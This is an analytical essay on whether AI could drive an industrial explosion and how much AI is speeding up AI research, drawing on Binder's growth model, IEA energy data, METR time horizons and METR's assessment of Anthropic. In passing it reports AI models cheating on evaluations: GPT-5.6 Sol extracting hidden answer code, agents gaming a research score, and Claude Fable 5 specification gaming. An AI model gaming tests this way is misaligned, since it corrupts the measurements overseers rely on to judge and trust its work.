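Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, estimated how quickly an economy could copy itself if AI and robots did all the work. The US government records what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and what equipment each one holds. Binder used these records to calculate the fastest the economy could grow if it put all its output into more machines, factories and power stations.

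If $100 worth of machines can replace those that wear out and produce another $70 worth each year, and the new machines start work immediately, the stock doubles in about a year. Binder's calculation applies this arithmetic to every industry at once, using the production methods of 2017 and no new technology.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* gives a growth rate of 0.56 a year if factories keep their present hours, which would double the economy in 15 months, and 0.79 a year if they run at an emergency pace, which would double it in 11 months.

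Construction delays lengthen these times. A factory that takes two years to build ties up its materials for about one year on average, since the builders add them gradually, and in a fast-growing economy those materials could have produced a lot elsewhere. If the average delay is ℓ years and g₀ is the growth rate without delays, a simplified version of the calculation gives

g = g₀ · e^(−gℓ)

This version applies one delay to all capital and ignores wear. Starting from 0.79, it gives a doubling time of 12 months if everything takes six months to build and 17 months if everything takes two years. The full calculation in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) also gives a doubling time of well under two years. If people consumed half the output, the doubling time would be 20 months, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels at today's costs would take closer to two years to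 double.

Binder notes that the one-year result agrees with other estimates that assume full automation, including one by Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, better choices of production method could shorten the time to between four and eight months.

These rates apply to an economy already arranged for growth, with far more heavy industry than any country has today. Getting there would take several years. In Binder's model of the transition, the output of machinery and metals doubles within months, but electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Even that is much faster than today, when world electricity demand is growing by just over 3.5 per cent a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 20 years.

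Chips may be the weakest part of the analysis. One reader objected that advanced chip production is so complex and has such long lead times that extra spending might not expand it quickly. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so the industry could start more plants to make up for the delays. But he admitted that a larger sector in the data could hide a bottleneck. The objection seems strong for the first few years, because a table of US industries contains little about chip-making machines that only one Dutch company makes, and production can depend entirely on a product that is a tiny share of total cost.

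The estimates also assume robots that can do any physical job, which don't yet exist. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could move to that one. Retraining them would take time, but still needing people for a small share of tasks wouldn't prevent production from doubling several times.

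### The constraints in 2026

Companies already have plenty of money for chips. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the largest technology companies' capital spending was more than $400 billion in 2025. Its April 2026 forecast was for a further 75 per cent rise that year, to at least $700 billion. But the companies can no longer pay for the whole expansion themselves, so growth also depends on how willing investors are to lend.

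More spending can't immediately end equipment shortages. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to last at least until the end of 2027. Its World Energy Outlook, published in November, also lists shortages of advanced chip packaging and power equipment, which the agency expects to persist for years, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

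Even so, the IEA tracks 93 large data centres built specifically for AI, and their capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts. It doubled about every seven months, which is faster than Binder's basic estimate for an entire automated economy. A small industry can grow this fast by outbidding others for workers, chips and electrical equipment. AI will be less able to do this as its share of the economy grows, and an economy as a whole has no other industries to draw from.

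In the November outlook, the IEA projects that the electricity use of all data centres will grow by about 16 per cent a year, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 1,000 in 2030. In April, when its projection for 2030 was slightly lower, the agency expected the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple over the same five years.

If electricity use triples by 2030 and chips keep becoming 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates they have been, AI computing will grow about 16-fold. At the leading companies' recent pace of roughly threefold a year, it would grow more than 240-fold over the same period. The leaders could take a larger share of the total, but they probably can't keep up that pace until 2030 if the IEA's projection is right. That projection assumes current government policies rather than an AI-driven industrial boom, so it is a reasonable guide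 to the next few years but weak evidence about what fully automated industry could do.

### Which delays could AI shorten?

AI could speed up the parts of this work that are mainly calculation and planning, such as chip design, fault-finding in fabs and construction scheduling. It could also help electricity grid operators run existing lines closer to their limits. WAM's *IEA* (2026) reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power plants, batteries and data centres, are waiting for grid connections worldwide. The IEA estimates that better grid technology and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of them connect in the near term. Even with AI's help, regulators would still have to change the rules.

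Construction needs machines and crews as well as plans. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so the typical one to two years is far above the minimum. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish most structures in three to six months, but someone would have to build the robots first.

Developers who won't wait for a grid connection can generate their own power from gas, but they often have to wait for turbines instead. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 per cent in 2025, and manufacturers are struggling to meet them. To supply a data centre reliably, an on-site gas plant also needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre uses.

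Raw materials look like a smaller obstacle. Binder estimates that once the economy has doubled several times and the best ores have run out, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might need two to three times as much equipment per tonne. This would lower the growth rate only from about 0.79 to 0.77 a year. Oil is the exception. Building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves, so industry would have to switch to other fuels.

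Getting permission to build is the step that more intelligence speeds up least. AI can write a planning application in minutes, but a council can still take a year to decide, and local opposition to data centres is growing. Binder argues that regulation would delay an industrial explosion without stopping it, because the profits would be enormous and construction would move to wherever it was allowed. This is plausible for ordinary factories but less convincing for advanced chips, because a government that controls the supply of lithography machines can affect what every other country can build.

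## How much AI research can AI do today?

AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, but the work that AI can't yet do limits how much faster research can go. Suppose AI does a share s of a project k times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. If AI does 90 per cent of the work ten times faster, that part takes 9 per cent of the original time and the rest still takes 10 per cent. The project then takes 19 per cent of the original time, which makes it about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI's part took no time, the project could be at most 10 times as fast.

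| Share of the work AI speeds up | Total gain if AI is 10 times as fast | Total gain if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The formula overstates the gain if s is measured after people have changed what they do. It should be the share of time that the work took before AI arrived, but people do more of a task when it takes them less time. Suppose a team used to spend 50 hours coding and 50 hours planning, and AI now does the coding almost instantly. The team can plan for 100 hours, which is enough for twice as many projects of the old kind. If AI writes code in that time that would have taken people 900 hours, it is doing 90 per cent of the work, and using that share in the formula gives a gain of 10. The real gain is somewhere between 2 and 10, depending on how useful the extra code is.

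Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Without AI, the company probably would not have spent that much of an engineer's time on them.

The formula also treats s as fixed, but automation keeps spreading. If AI's share rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the maximum gain rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. If AI took over half of the remaining human work each year, the maximum would double each year.

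### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of what AI can do alone. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI six times on each task and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
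|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to more than 270 hours |

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) lists the figures up to Claude Opus 4.6 and points out how uncertain the last one is, with a METR confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because there are too few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the current set, which METR (2026) introduced in January, take a person eight hours or longer. METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

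GPT-5.6 Sol added another problem, because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three estimates of its time horizon:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure
- 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
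- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR considers none of these robust. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model would not enable full automation of AI research.

A time horizon of 12 hours also doesn't mean that an AI can do any 12-hour job. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are self-contained and that a program can score the results. The people who set the human times had never seen the tasks, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new employee could do in two hours. An experienced employee might need much less time.

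GPT-5 has about a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks close to its time horizon, but that chance varies from task to task. It succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third. Running the same AI again therefore helps with only some of the tasks it fails.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, compares the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time on METR's tasks and on real work inside AI companies. On METR's tasks, this was about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. On real work, it was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests. Naam calculates that, for current models, projections from METR's data are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's.

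Part of that gap comes from METR's choice of programmers. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the relevant field can be up to ten times as fast as they are. That would leave a factor of three or four, probably because real work is messier. Time horizons are still useful for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to how much of a researcher's job AI can do.

### What share of the companies' work does AI do?

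Anthropic and OpenAI measure AI's share of the work in several ways, with very different results. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26 per cent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1 per cent in March. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents at the company worked 3.1 eight-hour days in August for every day of human work, or about three-quarters of all hours worked.

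None of these figures can be used directly as s in the formula. The share of code is too high, because coding is only part of research. The share of hours counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. The 26 per cent is probably too low, because it leaves out work in which AI helps a person who stays in charge, which still seems to be the usual arrangement. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October, and staff said research advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. METR also concluded that AI had probably sped up the company's progress.

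OpenAI has published the most detail on success rates. The November update to its *Research acceleration* reports that agents working alone completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

The type of task matters at least as much as its length. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from the same report in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

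| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. Researchers may have learned which tasks suit an agent, which would exaggerate the improvement, or they may have moved on to harder tasks, which would hide some of it.

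Agents also do much better with help. In OpenAI's September data, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

OpenAI also asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind its newest models. Pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that one researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

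### Research with a score to improve

AI does best when a program can measure the result. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

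Such a large gain is possible only when the starting code is slow. METR gave six models code that was much harder to improve. It held the record in March 2026 in the public contest to train a small language model, and people had already improved it dozens of times. Each run had a budget of $10,000. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise.

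METR summarises the result as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. Estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. The contest's organiser thought about 70 per cent of the AI's ideas could in principle be used, though many weren't very original.

The most impressive result on a research problem comes from an Anthropic experiment of April 2026. The problem was how a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a strong model learns from a weak model's judgements instead of from correct answers. The score is the share of the lost performance that a method recovers:

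(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak model does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. If the floor were 60 per cent and the ceiling 80, a method that reached 70 per cent would score 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for a total of 800 hours and reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000, according to Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, tested them and shared what they found.

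The comparison is uneven because the researchers only tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. People also chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the agents sometimes found unexpected ways to cheat on the score. The winning method didn't transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic uses in its products. Even so, the agents designed every experiment themselves, which is a large part of what researchers do.

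AI agents have done less well on another scored test, PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours on one H100 chip to turn a small language model with no assistant training into a useful assistant. In the original tests, the best agent's models averaged 23.2 per cent across the benchmarks, while the versions released by the models' own developers, who weren't limited to ten hours on one chip, averaged 51.1 per cent. On one narrow skill, calling software functions correctly, a model trained by GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 89 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the developers' version.

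METR (2026) cautions that reports of AI contributions to research are hard to generalise from because they are biased towards successes.

### Research without a score

Much of AI research has no score to improve. Someone has to decide which question to ask, what evidence would settle it and whether the answer is interesting. One way to test AI on such work is to send its papers to reviewers who don't know who wrote them. AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI, came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote three papers for a workshop at a major AI conference in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance.

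The acceptance of an AI-written paper is weaker evidence of research ability than it sounds. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes.

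Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character.

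Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in credit for using the model and a separate budget for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, and the original authors then graded the paper on the conference's scale of 1 to 6. The papers scored 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject").

The agents handled the engineering better than expected. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the only error the agents couldn't fix was a fault in the software that ran them. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

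The agents then gave up on the good ideas too soon. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small tests with artificial data. It then concluded that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work and spent the rest of its time defending that claim. The author who graded its paper called this conclusion "a huge leap".

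Both agents could ask another AI to review their drafts. Over about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than designing a better study. Each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

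The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The agents also had to submit something, which may have led them to submit weak papers where a person might have started again. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The original authors had spent months on the work, but more time or money would probably not have changed the agents' results much, since they left much of their budgets unused.

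### What the failures have in common

In most of these cases, AI can carry out an experiment but is much less reliable at judging what to do with the result. The agents in the shadow evaluation could not tell a promising idea that had failed a weak test from a bad idea. Researchers at OpenAI told the company that its agents lack "research taste" and produce work that needs close checking before anyone uses it at a larger scale. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that tasks that appear complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to fix.

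Agents are also bad at judging when to stop. Kirgis and colleagues point out that on PostTrainBench, someone had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its ten hours were up. They suggest that models have learned from human writing how long work takes people and are poor at estimating how much an agent can do in an hour.

Newer models have clearly improved on tasks with a score. In one contest, the goal is to train an image-recognition network to 94 per cent accuracy as fast as possible, and the record was 1.98 seconds. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 beat the record, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Fable 5 also tended to meet the literal terms of a task while missing its purpose.

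The evidence on judgement is more mixed. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found real data to work with, which the earlier one had mostly failed to do. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The agent also made no new contribution. When the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the instructions for the original agents, it made sweeping changes based on single examples, much the same mistake the agents had made.

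Anthropic has found some improvement in its models' research judgement. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51 per cent of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64 per cent. Anthropic chose only moments when the person had gone wrong, so this doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than its researchers, but the comparison between the two models is fair.

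Nobody has published a shadow evaluation of GPT-6 Astra or its successor, so the clearest examples of failure come from models that are several months old. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. An OpenAI pretraining researcher claimed to be better than AI at choosing ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

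It is also unclear how much of this judgement AI progress requires. Anthropic argues that major new ideas are years apart and that most progress is incremental, as researchers scale something up, find what breaks and fix it. It estimates that choosing directions is less than a tenth of the work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much the leading companies depend on open-ended research.

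If choosing directions took 5 per cent of researchers' time and AI did everything else instantly, the formula would give a maximum speedup of 20 times. But the formula measures only time, and a bad choice of direction can waste all the work that follows. The agent that rejected its six approaches in 14 hours had more than 100 hours left, and it used them to produce a thorough paper that its grader gave the lowest possible score.

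## Has AI progress already sped up, and is AI the cause?

An AI system that is bad at choosing research directions can still speed up the people who choose them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has made AI improve faster, because companies use new models internally before releasing them and never release some. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data in the second half of 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

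### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes what its staff found between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models.

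Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models for the analysis. One METR team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### How much faster?

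METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the new pace at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. Cunningham and colleagues found that ten times as much training compute raises the ordinary ECI score by about 15 points. If Anthropic's version has a similar scale, a year of progress used to raise the score as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, and now raises it as much as a more than 80-fold increase would.

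The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried different assumptions about how the test tasks vary in difficulty, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

The estimate also depends on which models METR includes. Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it adds newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). When METR includes models from all developers, the speed-up falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than theirs.

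Most of the METR staff on the project estimated that AI progress was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. METR had considered a clear acceleration unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on compute.

The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Messier work may not have sped up as much, and Naam's comparison of tests with real work inside OpenAI and Google suggests that the gap is large. But the index can also miss progress. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, relays METR's observation that AI's mathematics scores haven't begun rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve some of the field's most famous problems.

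Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that capabilities must be improving, or be about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI must be a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. METR used figures from the private version of that document to calculate a speed-up of 1.97, which is below 2 by far less than the uncertainty in the estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a stock market filing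 that it has crossed the threshold.

### One big jump or a steeper trend?

Claude Mythos Preview was trained in a much larger run than Anthropic's earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. If scores jumped once and then continued on a slightly steeper trend, a line fitted to all the recent models' scores would exaggerate the lasting speed-up. Rodriguez reports that Toby Ord allowed for such a jump and got a speed-up of about 1.4 times.

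Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend. At a rate of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, a training run about 2.4 times larger than the trend predicted would be enough to explain the gap. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later but isn't one of the larger Mythos models, scored only about one point above the trend.

METR found that a jump alone doesn't fit the scores. According to dprkay, who redrew METR's graph in several ways, a jump plus a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fits them quite well.

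| How to calculate the change | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's models, without the newest unreleased ones | 1.7 |
| A jump at Mythos, then a steeper trend | 1.6 |
| Ord's allowance for the larger training run | 1.4 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The public scores therefore support some acceleration, but most of these estimates are well below 2. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the analysis that Anthropic did not redact. METR does report that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is a fair defence of METR's reasoning, but readers have to take METR's word for most of the difference between 1.4 and 2.

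### Did reasoning models cause the acceleration?

AI progress had already sped up in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the industry's best ECI score began rising about 90 per cent faster around April of that year. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Companies train these models largely by trial and error on problems with checkable answers.

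Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on a coding test called WeirdML. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early results, scored it only on how well it predicted the next six months of results, then added one more result and repeated the process.

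Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. The best predictions overall came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the test can't determine the exact form of growth.

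WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that companies have not trained their models for. But it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

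People invented reasoning models, so this acceleration didn't need a feedback loop. Anthropic's later acceleration might have the same cause, if it benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. In comments on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models drove the industry's acceleration in 2024. Anthropic's models showed no change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If AI agents had doubled the industry's pace a second time, the industry would now be improving about four times as fast as it originally was. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once, by a factor of about 2.

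METR accepts that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look too large. It also argues that a breakthrough or a burst of hiring might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. But in Epoch AI's analysis, reasoning models brought a lasting rise in the rate of progress as well as a jump, which weakens that argument.

However, the late move to large-scale reasoning training that nostalgebraist proposes would probably have required a sharp rise in compute for that training. METR saw compute figures for the different kinds of training and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic might still have found better ways to use the compute it had.

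### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, this means that without AI it would be 1.2 times the old pace, because other causes account for 20 per cent of the increase. METR thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

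The acceleration began around October 2025, roughly when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, and this timing is part of the public evidence that AI contributed. Interviews also suggest how AI could have helped. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

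METR could not publicly describe its estimates of algorithmic progress, several important intermediate measures, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It also saw each team's reported uplift and records of which staff had contributed to progress. With such data, a reader could perhaps check whether the areas that used AI most also sped up most. The public evidence shows only that scores rose faster while AI use was growing, which is much weaker support for a causal claim. According to METR, even people who saw the redacted evidence could interpret it in several ways.

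Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

METR's exclusion of training compute also leaves open another possible cause, the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

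speed of software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles what researchers can do, each chip becomes more valuable for research because there are more ideas to test on it. If the cost of another chip stays the same, the company does best by doubling its research compute too. Software progress then doubles, because 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. The extra labour alone would have raised it only 1.46-fold.

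On this basis, Tadepalli divides METR's 80 per cent into 44 per cent for AI and 36 per cent for research compute, leaving 20 per cent for other causes. Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic could get more research chips without the price rising steeply. AI's share would reach 80 per cent only if every doubling of research compute made further compute about 2.5 times as expensive. The 36 per cent is an estimate, because Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives.

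If Anthropic used more chips because AI had made experiments easier to set up, then without AI it would also have lost the benefit of the extra chips, and METR's 80 per cent could be right. But a software-only loop can't add chips, so the lower figure is the better guide to how strong such a loop would be.

### Why uplift is not acceleration

Anthropic's employees reported in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The employees voted by emoji in informal Slack polls, and METR regards the results as very weak evidence.

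Under the assumptions below, even a true twelvefold uplift would make AI progress only about 2.5 times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, 12 times the labour with the same research compute makes software progress 12^0.55, or 3.9, times as fast. The overall figure is lower because it assumes that better software had previously provided half of all AI progress, and that hardware continues to provide the other half at its old pace. The table applies the same assumptions to other levels of uplift.

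| Uplift across all research labour | Software progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| 4 times | 2.1 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast |
| 7.4 times | 3 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 12 times | 3.9 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast |

To double the overall pace without more research compute, AI would have to multiply the company's research labour by more than seven. If research compute grew by the same factor, tripling labour would be enough.

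Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer uplift from the amount of code that Anthropic produces. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors added 8 times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each project needs fixed amounts of code and other work. By Amdahl's law, they could then complete at most twice as many projects, and so produce at most twice as much code, even if coding became instant. An eightfold rise suggests that extra code can partly replace other work, or that much of the extra code is wasted.

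In a simple model, research output is the square root of the product of code and other work. If researchers keep dividing their time equally between the two, 8 times the code means an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that all the standard economic models gave an uplift above 2 if a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. One reader of Kwa's post objected that a team may test many more ideas but find good ones no more often than before. Others at METR also disagree with the conclusion. Even if Kwa is right, an uplift of 2 would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast under the assumptions in the table.

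Greenblatt had earlier disputed a claim that Mythos made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he points out that people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which can make the productivity gain look large while adding little to research. He proposed interviewing employees who had thought carefully about the question and correcting their answers for this effect. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. After METR's assessment, he said he had been seriously wrong.

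OpenAI gauged productivity indirectly by asking 101 research employees what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. It reports median answers of 40 per cent of their team's staff and, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. If 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. In Greenblatt's model, the compute answer implies an uplift of only about 1.3. These figures would be too low if employees imagined falling back on older agents rather than having none, but they are far below 12.

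People can be wrong about whether AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to list real tasks from their own projects and randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* reports that the programmers expected AI to speed up their work by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had sped them up by 20 per cent, but the tasks had actually taken 19 per cent longer with AI.

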